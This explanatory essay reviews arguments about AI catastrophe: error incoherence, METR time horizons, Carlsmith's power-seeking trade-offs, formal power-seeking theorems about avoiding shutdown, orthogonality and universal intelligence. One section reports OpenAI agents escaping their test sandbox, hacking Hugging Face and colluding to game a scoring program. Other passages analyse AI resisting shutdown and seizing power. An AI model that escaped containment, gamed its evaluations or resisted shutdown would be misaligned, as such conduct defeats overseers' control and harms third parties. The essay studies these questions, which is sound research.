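Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. An example with squared errors shows how this works:

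| Four answers (the correct answer is 10) | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

A model that always answers 14 behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while one that alternates between 6 and 14 isn't consistently pursuing any goal.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though the long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones.

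Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models, or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim at sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

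RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accused the paper of equivocation, the same fault that Grace found in the doom argument. The paper calls a model incoherent if its remaining errors are mostly random, however few they are, whereas in ordinary English an incoherent agent is confused and can't carry out a plan. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a new one has a bias² of 2 and a variance of 8. Incoherence rises from 40 to 80 percent, even though the new model has a fifth of the variance and a tenth of the total error.

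In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that the blog post about the work had overstated what it meant for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Another researcher defended the main result and argued that measured trends in the kinds of errors that models make will predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

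That may be right for ordinary mistakes. But the measurement can't detect the failure pessimists fear most, which is a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Such a system would answer test questions correctly, so it would add nothing to either part of the error.

The result for long reasoning also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Errors would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that a single measure of incoherence combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

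Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts can reduce variance. With a bias² of 4 and a variance of 4, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 1, and incoherence falls from 50 to 20 percent. An agent can't average over an action it can take only once, such as sending an email, but a group of agents that confer before acting might get some of the same benefit.

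### Longer tasks

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A March 2026 correction cut METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with the more than two hundredfold increase from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

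These figures are compatible with the hot mess result. METR counts successes, while Hägele and colleagues looked at the errors that remain. A model can finish much longer tasks than its predecessor, and its failures can still be more random.

AI progress on long tasks tests Soares's view that success at such tasks comes with wanting things, which he called "almost tautological" in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. If he was right, AI systems must want things much more strongly now. In his behaviorist sense they probably do, since a model can't complete a day's work without recovering from many setbacks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* separately supports part of the connection, treating persistence and adaptability as abilities that long tasks depend on. It reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95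 with performance on real programming problems. The results are preliminary, and more capable models might simply do better on both measures.

The obstacles in METR's tasks are mostly software problems, not people who want the model to stop. A model could have a time horizon of 16 hours, or of 16 months, and still stop as soon as someone tells it to.

### Is a little steering enough?

In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Joseph Carlsmith grants that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it pursued them as hard as possible. But he denies that people need to build such systems. Companies may want AI that works toward results years away, but he sees no strong commercial reason for one that cares about the whole future of the universe. Some useful work, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behavior,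 needs no long-term goals.

Carlsmith would rather build AI that follows instructions without trying to maximize instruction-following. An agent that tried to maximize it would resist shutdown, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Carlsmith's AI would consider only whether its present action follows its instructions, just as someone who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. If instructed to make money over several years, it would plan for several years, but only because the instruction requires that, and it would stop if then told to stop.

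Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI will have a huge mix of complicated preferences, of which "at least one is likely to be open-ended", meaning that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. The number of preferences matters a great deal. If each one independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, an AI with 50 preferences would have a 92 percent chance of having at least one open-ended preference, compared with 23 percent for an AI with five. Carlsmith doubts that the book gives a strong argument for so many preferences, and notes that some pessimistic scenarios involve an AI with a single strange goal.

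Even one open-ended preference gives the AI only *a* reason to seize power. Carlsmith compares that reason with others: how satisfied the AI is with its best permitted option, how much it dislikes the steps involved in taking power (its *inhibition*), and how much it would lose by trying and failing. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI weighs these as simple numbers, counting gains and losses from its best permitted option. It will try to seize power if its expected gain is greater than its inhibition:

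| Gain if it succeeds (invented figures) | Loss if it fails | Inhibition | It tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | It never tries |

In the third row, the AI barely wants power, but it still acts once success is almost certain. Pessimists expect a superhuman AI to be in that position, able to take over while giving up almost nothing. They can also challenge the last row, because inhibition applies to particular actions, and an AI with thousands of possible routes to power might find one that its scruples don't cover. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, even for an AI with thoroughly human scruples. He also thinks that relying on the scruples of AI systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

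Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the AI is. Carlsmith is thinking of systems of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later systems safe. If such a system tried to take over, it would be far from certain to succeed, and people can lower its chances further by limiting what it has access to. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a system that would be certain to succeed. A degree of goal-directedness that is safe in the first kind of system may not be safe in the second.

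Pessimists also doubt that a system would stay only partly goal-directed for long. It might repair its own inconsistencies, and companies are deliberately training AI to keep working toward distant results. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. A commenter on the *Hot Mess* critique added that a sufficiently intelligent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one. If so, an AI's inconsistency protects people only while the gap in ability is small.

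### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI gave both sides a case to examine. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, several models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased, highly capable research model. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

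Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the results.

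These agents planned over days, adapted to setbacks and treated barriers that people had put up as problems to solve. The block-stacking models of 2025, by contrast, often took too few measurements, though the tests were very different. The agents were goal-directed in a sense that METR's time horizons don't measure. But according to the investigators, they were trying to do well on a test, which is far from an open-ended wish to control the future.

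Pessimists can point out that such a modest aim was enough to lead the model to attack another company. Avoiding long-term ambitions, as Carlsmith recommends, would not have prevented the attack by itself. But the two other protections he relies on, inhibition and limits on what a system can reach, both failed. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence of what a capable model does with weak inhibitions than of how often a released model would do the same.

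The attack doesn't fit well with the view that AI failures are random accidents, because hundreds of agents made the same kind of mistake. However, the agents had been in contact, so their mistakes weren't independent, and about 500 others didn't join in. The attack better fits an exception that Hägele and colleagues made to their own forecast. They warned that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the model's consistent pursuit of that objective could come to cause most of its errors as it becomes more capable. A model that has learned to get its results accepted, whether or not they deserve to be, would behave much as these agents did.

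The motive the investigators found is consistent with two very different kinds of system. If the agents would have stopped once the scoring program accepted their results, they pursued their goal strongly but within limits, as a chess program does. If they would have gone on to protect those results from every later check, they were closer to Bostrom's machine, which has the goal of making only 32 paperclips but keeps recounting them forever.

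## Do theorems about power-seeking supply the missing precision?

Bostrom's paperclip counter never stops because a little more time and matter always helps it. He thought the same was true of most goals, but he didn't define "most" or "helps". Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to supply definitions and prove something with them. Its theorems concern agents that pursue reward perfectly, but Alex Turner, who led the work, later argued that a trained system need not pursue reward. That limits what the theorems can tell us about trained systems.

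### Counting goals at a fork

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's environment as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to any given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An agent is optimal if no other way of choosing actions would earn it more reward over time.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it treats each reward function as a goal. A state's power is the reward per step that an optimal agent starting there would earn from the next step onward, averaged over many reward functions.

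Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left path leads to a room where it switches off for good. The right path leads to a hall that opens onto a library and a garden, and the robot can settle in either. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot is so patient that only the room where it ends up matters. Turning left has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Turning right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turning right is also better two times in three, because each room is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of the three are on the right. If the hall led to 99 rooms, turning right would be better 99 times in 100.

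The theorems don't require rewards drawn at random. They start from any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling the same numbers among the states. If the numbers for the three rooms are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways:

| Off room | Library | Garden | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
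| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Four shuffles favor the right turn and two favor the left because of a symmetry. If we swap the labels of the off room and the library, the robot's only option on the left becomes one of its two options on the right. Whenever some relabeling fits one move's options inside another's in this way, and the two moves lead to separate parts of the world, at least as many shuffles favor the move with more options as favor the other. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that optimal agents "tend to" seek power.

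Shutdown is the most important case for these theorems, because models often represent it as a state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single frozen screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings open. A patient agent will therefore avoid dying under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

If the robot cared only about its next step, it would compare one state on the left with one on the right, and random rewards would favor neither. It also isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one move has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the first is a detour for most goals and is the best move only one time in three.

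### Airplane windows and counting sheep

Now suppose engineers successfully train the robot to switch itself off when it finishes work. The robot values the off room at 10, the library at 1 and the garden at 0, so it turns left every time. The theorem is still true, since four of the six shuffles of those numbers favor turning right, but the robot acts only on the rewards it has.

The theorem matters a little more if the training sometimes fails. Suppose it fails 5 percent of the time, and a robot whose training failed values the rooms at random. The chance that the robot turns right is two thirds of 5 percent, or about 3 percent. With 99 rooms on the right, the chance rises to 4.95 percent, and no number of rooms can push it above 5. The forecast depends mostly on how often training fails, which we can't learn from the theorem.

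Garfinkel made the same objection in his 80,000 Hours interview, using airplane windows as an example. If an airplane has 100 windows and each could be open or shut, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all shut. Yet passengers don't expect an open window in flight, because engineers don't pick the arrangement at random. Garfinkel can accept that most possible designs would be disastrous without concluding that the design people build will probably be disastrous.

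A pessimist can answer that engineers can see whether a window is shut, while nobody can reliably read an AI's goals. This is a good reply, but it relies on AI systems being hard to train and check. Anyone who accepts that already has most of the argument without counting designs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to reasoning about shuffled values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, but most ways of shuffling his values among these options would favor a crime. That doesn't make him lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values. The theorem's model contains no training process, so it can't show that an AI with safe values could easily have had dangerous ones.

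Thorstad's most original objection concerns how we count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose the fork's left turn led to 98 sheep-counting rooms and the right turn still led to the library and the garden. By the same reasoning, we should expect the robot to turn left 98 times in 100, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

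That may seem absurd, probably because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting rooms as much the same. In that case, the number of states on each side is not good evidence of what an agent would choose. Yudkowsky's optimization score had a similar problem, since regrouping the places where a cup could land changed the score. A defender of the theorem can reply that life outside the off room really contains more variety, but how much that matters depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to avoid assumptions about that.

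Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that when they say "most", they count every shuffle equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also warned that learned behavior is rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Even with random goals, an agent may not pursue power that would be useful to it, because the drawbacks of pursuing it could outweigh the benefits. Grace made this point about controlling the universe, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes it about becoming a billionaire in *Instrumental Divergence*. Pessimists sometimes reply that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's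 desires. Bales and colleagues cite a related argument by Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the goals of the improved version.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent machine's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. If the machine makes only one choice, between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, because for any desires that favor the first act, there are equally likely mirror-image desires that favor the second. This holds even if one of the two acts is disempowering humanity.

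Some biases do appear in more complicated decisions. When there are at least three options, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many cases it is also more likely to keep its present desires, for the same reason that the robot turns right. Suppose that changing its desires would guarantee that it later picks A, while keeping them would let it choose between A and B. If the machine's feelings about the three possible results are independent random draws, it keeps its desires two times in three, because two of the three results follow from keeping them.

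The remaining bias is toward acts that allow more choices later, which sounds like power-seeking. Gallow shows that it can work against self-preservation. Suppose the machine can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so a machine that picks a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing it.

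Gallow concludes that random desires give only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. But Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results also depend on random sampling. The risk depends on whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have. If we shouldn't expect those goals to be random, Gallow's 50–50 result should reassure us no more than Turner's theorem should alarm us.

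Thorstad also asks how strongly agents would pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Far fewer people would seek permanent control over humanity. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs AI systems to want power so strongly that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries may seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

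The critics therefore reject different steps:

| Critic | What the critic can accept | Step the critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Most possible designs would be dangerous | So the design people build probably will be |
| Gallow | Power would often be useful to have | So an agent with random desires will probably pursue it |
| Thorstad | Optimal agents often keep their options open | So many agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity |

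### A more general theorem

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to save what is right in the original idea. His agents maximize expected utility over final outcomes instead of collecting rewards from state to state. An agent's power in a given position is the range of lotteries it can bring about from there. He assumes only that the random process producing the agents' utilities treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes.

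He then compares pairs of positions, and his theorems depend on how one position surpasses the other:

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| It also leaves room to improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
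| It offers all the same lotteries and some others, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| After relabeling, it also leaves room to improve in every direction | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |

For example, an agent that stays on can still do nothing, so it can bring about whatever would have happened if it had switched off, plus other outcomes. But this treats "obeyed the order to switch off" and "stayed on and did nothing" as the same outcome. If the agent cares about obeying, these are different outcomes, and it can't reach the first by staying on. As with utility functions over histories, the prediction depends on what we count as an outcome.

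Gallow had complained that the value of power is trivial on some definitions, since free power is useful in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that his proofs are fairly simple, but he points out that they imply an agent will give something up for power. In the second row of the table, there is always some small risk of a bad outcome that the agent will accept to reach the stronger position. The results still cover few real decisions, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

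Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that random agents will tend to follow. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one in six chance of each of the others.

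| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't tell which position a random agent would probably choose, so neither position is simply more powerful.

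Absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it includes both abilities. No expected utility maximizer would prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about an AI that could realistically take over the world, and much less so about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This fits the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine a system certain to succeed, and Carlsmith, who considers weaker ones.

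But the theorems don't account for what an agent must give up or risk to gain power. Tarsney thinks the most interesting number would be the chance that an AI seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would badly set back its goals, but he leaves that calculation to others. He also sets aside agents that dislike seizing power in itself. He suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a matching attraction. That may be right, but developers can train an AI to have the dislike.

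### Do trained agents inherit the tendency?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to bring the theorems closer to the systems engineers train. They dropped the assumption that agents are optimal and asked only whether changing an agent's settings can easily redirect it to different outcomes. In the fork example, if two settings send the robot down the hall for every one that sends it to the off room, then most settings send it down the hall, even if it makes many mistakes. This answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but it still counts settings without showing which ones developers will choose.

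Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, addressed training more directly. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and asked what the agent would do if it could avoid shutdown in a new situation. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown. If the robot's training never involved the off room, the library or the garden, all six shuffles in the earlier table are consistent with its training, and the chance that it avoids the off room is again two in three. If training repeatedly rewarded it for switching off, only the first two rows remain, and in both the robot goes left to the off room.

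The result improves on the original theorem because it specifies which goals training leaves open. But "likely" still depends on how those goals are weighted. Equal weights are probably wrong, since the CoinRun agent went where the coin had always been instead of somewhere random. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about machines that refuse to be switched off and people who accept orders they dislike, so they already have learned associations with shutdown. Those associations might make resistance more or less likely, and we can't determine which by counting the goals that training leaves open.

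Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence that the goals of language models aren't arbitrary. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives. The answer shows that the model understood what people would want, but it is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do, because a model can easily say the right thing and a deceptive system would say the same.

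### Power over what?

The word "power" has several meanings in this debate, and the theorems use different ones from the claim about catastrophe:

| Sense of "power" | Must one party's gain be another's loss? | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| The average reward an optimal agent could earn across many goals | No | Optimal agents often seek it, given the right symmetry |
| The range of lotteries an agent can bring about | No | Random expected utility maximizers often prefer it |
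| The ability to pursue one's own ends without cost | No | Nothing, since it is useful by definition |
| Control that leaves people unable to stop or correct the agent | Yes | Nothing directly |

Tarsney illustrates the gap with friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend could therefore be certain of getting any toppings just by suggesting them, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Likewise, Thorstad notes that an AI seeking power in Turner's sense might be putting itself in the best position to help humanity or save the whales.

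Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Shutdown is the clearest example, since either people can switch the machine off or they can't. The formal notion of power comes closest here to the one the pessimists need, because an AI that keeps its options open by resisting shutdown takes an option away from people. But preventing one shutdown falls far short of taking over the world, and Gallow argues that getting rid of people might even reduce a machine's options, because other agents tend to create new decisions for it to make. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

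The catastrophe claim therefore needs a different notion of power from the formal one. To reach that claim from the formal results, a pessimist has to add that the AI's extra options would come at people's expense, that the AI would value those options more than it minded the harm, and that training tends to produce goals of that kind. These premises are most plausible for an AI within reach of near-total control, where Tarsney's results are also strongest. The last two premises are about what trained systems want, and counting goals can't establish them.

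## Does "intelligence" keep one meaning through the argument?

What a trained system wants would matter less if any sufficiently intelligent machine could see that a harmful goal was wrong and give it up. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence guarantees this. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the thesis is true only if "intelligence" means something narrower than it does in the rest of the argument, which they reconstruct roughly like this:

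1. *Singularity claim*: people could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. *Orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. *Conclusion*: superintelligent AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". In the singularity claim, they take it to mean *general intelligence*, the kind humans have but much more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the argument equivocates and its conclusion doesn't follow. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of the machine's mind, and the other part might lead it to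 drop a bad goal.

### Can one sense serve both premises?

Müller and Cannon try each sense of intelligence in both premises. If it means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. An intellect far better than ours in almost every domain should be able to reconsider its goals too.

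Suppose intelligence means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, already has a lot of it, but it is no threat because its planning covers nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its planning includes its owner and its power supply. Müller and Cannon compare the first kind of machine to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and the second to a general, who keeps working out which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think as broadly as the general would not also question whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

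They illustrate this with an improved AlphaGo. On the classic view, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" or decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary.

The line is less arbitrary than it looks. Robbing a bank affects whether the program wins, so a program that cares only about winning has a reason to consider it. It has no such reason to accept that other things matter more than winning. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, so she has changed only her means. Müller and Cannon also put some thoughts on the wrong side of the line. For example, they assume the program couldn't conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but a program that needs people's cooperation would often be more likely to win if it kept its promises.

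In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that all intelligence is instrumental. He distinguished being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. But if it takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", it would reject the claim, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

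Häggström also explained why a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. He allowed for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changed its goal, and promising 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

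The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

Häggström admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to obey. He doubts this but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Even if such truths existed, humans might not survive. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a machine might replace people with matter arranged to feel more of it.

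### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. Dung allows that a superintelligence might answer ethical questions better than anyone else and write excellent papers on ethics, but it might still want only paperclips.

Many philosophers accept *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward it. Internalism seems to imply that a machine that knew right from wrong would care about the difference. Dung replies that internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist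 would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but internalism wouldn't have prevented the killing.

The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support. Language models can easily explain why people shouldn't break into a company's computers, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, did so anyway.

Dung discusses a harder objection from Peter Railton. Railton cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence with terrible goals would be possible but unlikely to arise by default. Dung answers that Railton's evidence concerns abilities, and a machine can have moral abilities without moral goals. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but showing that a superintelligence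 could have terrible goals doesn't settle Railton's point about which systems training is likely to produce.

Intelligence can therefore have the same meaning in both of Müller and Cannon's premises, which is skill at finding means to ends across nearly every subject, including the machine's own situation and the people around it. A machine with this skill could outmaneuver people without judging its final goal.

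But Häggström's reply assumes a machine with a single fixed standard for comparing goals, which is close to assuming a utility maximizer. A machine with many wants could use some of them to judge the others, as people seem to do when they change their minds about what matters. Showing that "intelligence" keeps one meaning doesn't settle whether trained systems have such a fixed standard, because that is a question about their goals.

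### A formula for intelligence

Skill at finding means to ends in many situations is close to the best-known precise definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they imagined an agent that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads.

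With two fair coins, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, guessing one is right only 18 percent of the time, and guessing two is right 81 percent of the time. An agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two earns more, so the measure rewards learning.

The full measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could reproduce:

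universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decision making but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

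Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires knowing K. Finding K means ruling out every program shorter than the shortest one found so far. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A calculation can get closer and closer to the true score, but a practical test can only approximate it.

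### The choice of language

The score also depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language that people use to measure the length of programs. A game that takes a few symbols to describe in one language may take many in another. The program lengths here are unrealistically short, to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Environment (invented figures) | Bits in language A | Bits in language B | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
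|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Card game | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In language A, the maze has a weight of 1/2, the card game 1/4 and chess 1/8. The first agent scores 0.59 and the second 0.34. Language B swaps the weights of the maze and chess, and the scores become 0.29 and 0.60. By this measure the second agent is now the more intelligent one, although neither agent has changed.

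Mathematicians had reason to hope that the choice of language wouldn't matter much. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most a constant. For a system that only predicts a sequence of symbols, a poor choice causes a limited number of extra mistakes, because the system is shown the right answer after each prediction and corrects itself.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that agents have no such protection. They considered AIXI, the theoretical reward maximizer, which starts out expecting simple environments and by definition gets the highest possible score in its own language. Some languages have a very short program for a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives no reward ever again once it departs from the routine. With such a language,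 AIXI starts out almost certain that departing would end all reward. It therefore follows the routine, however silly, unless the routine promises almost no reward, and so never finds out that departing was safe.

Leike and Hutter used this to prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured in a different language, and that any computer program can score arbitrarily close to the maximum in some language. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that using a natural language, perhaps one with short translators to and from some standard language, would still require someone to choose the standard.

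The weights create another difficulty for the doom argument. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost completely on the ones below that. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of about one in 10³⁰. The contest that matters in the doom argument, between an AI and the world's governments, is probably complicated enough to have almost no effect on the score.

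The formula doesn't fit the orthogonality thesis well either. Legg and Hutter's agent always has the goal of getting reward, and the environment determines what earns it. A machine that cared only about paperclips would ignore most rewards and get a low score, however clever it was. A defender of the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal has to measure intelligence by what a machine could achieve if it wanted to. That seems the right notion, but it is different from the one in the formula.

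Pessimists' arguments don't depend on the formula or on Yudkowsky's score in bits. The formula's failure shows only that nobody has a neutral way to put all minds on one scale.

### No single day of human-level AI

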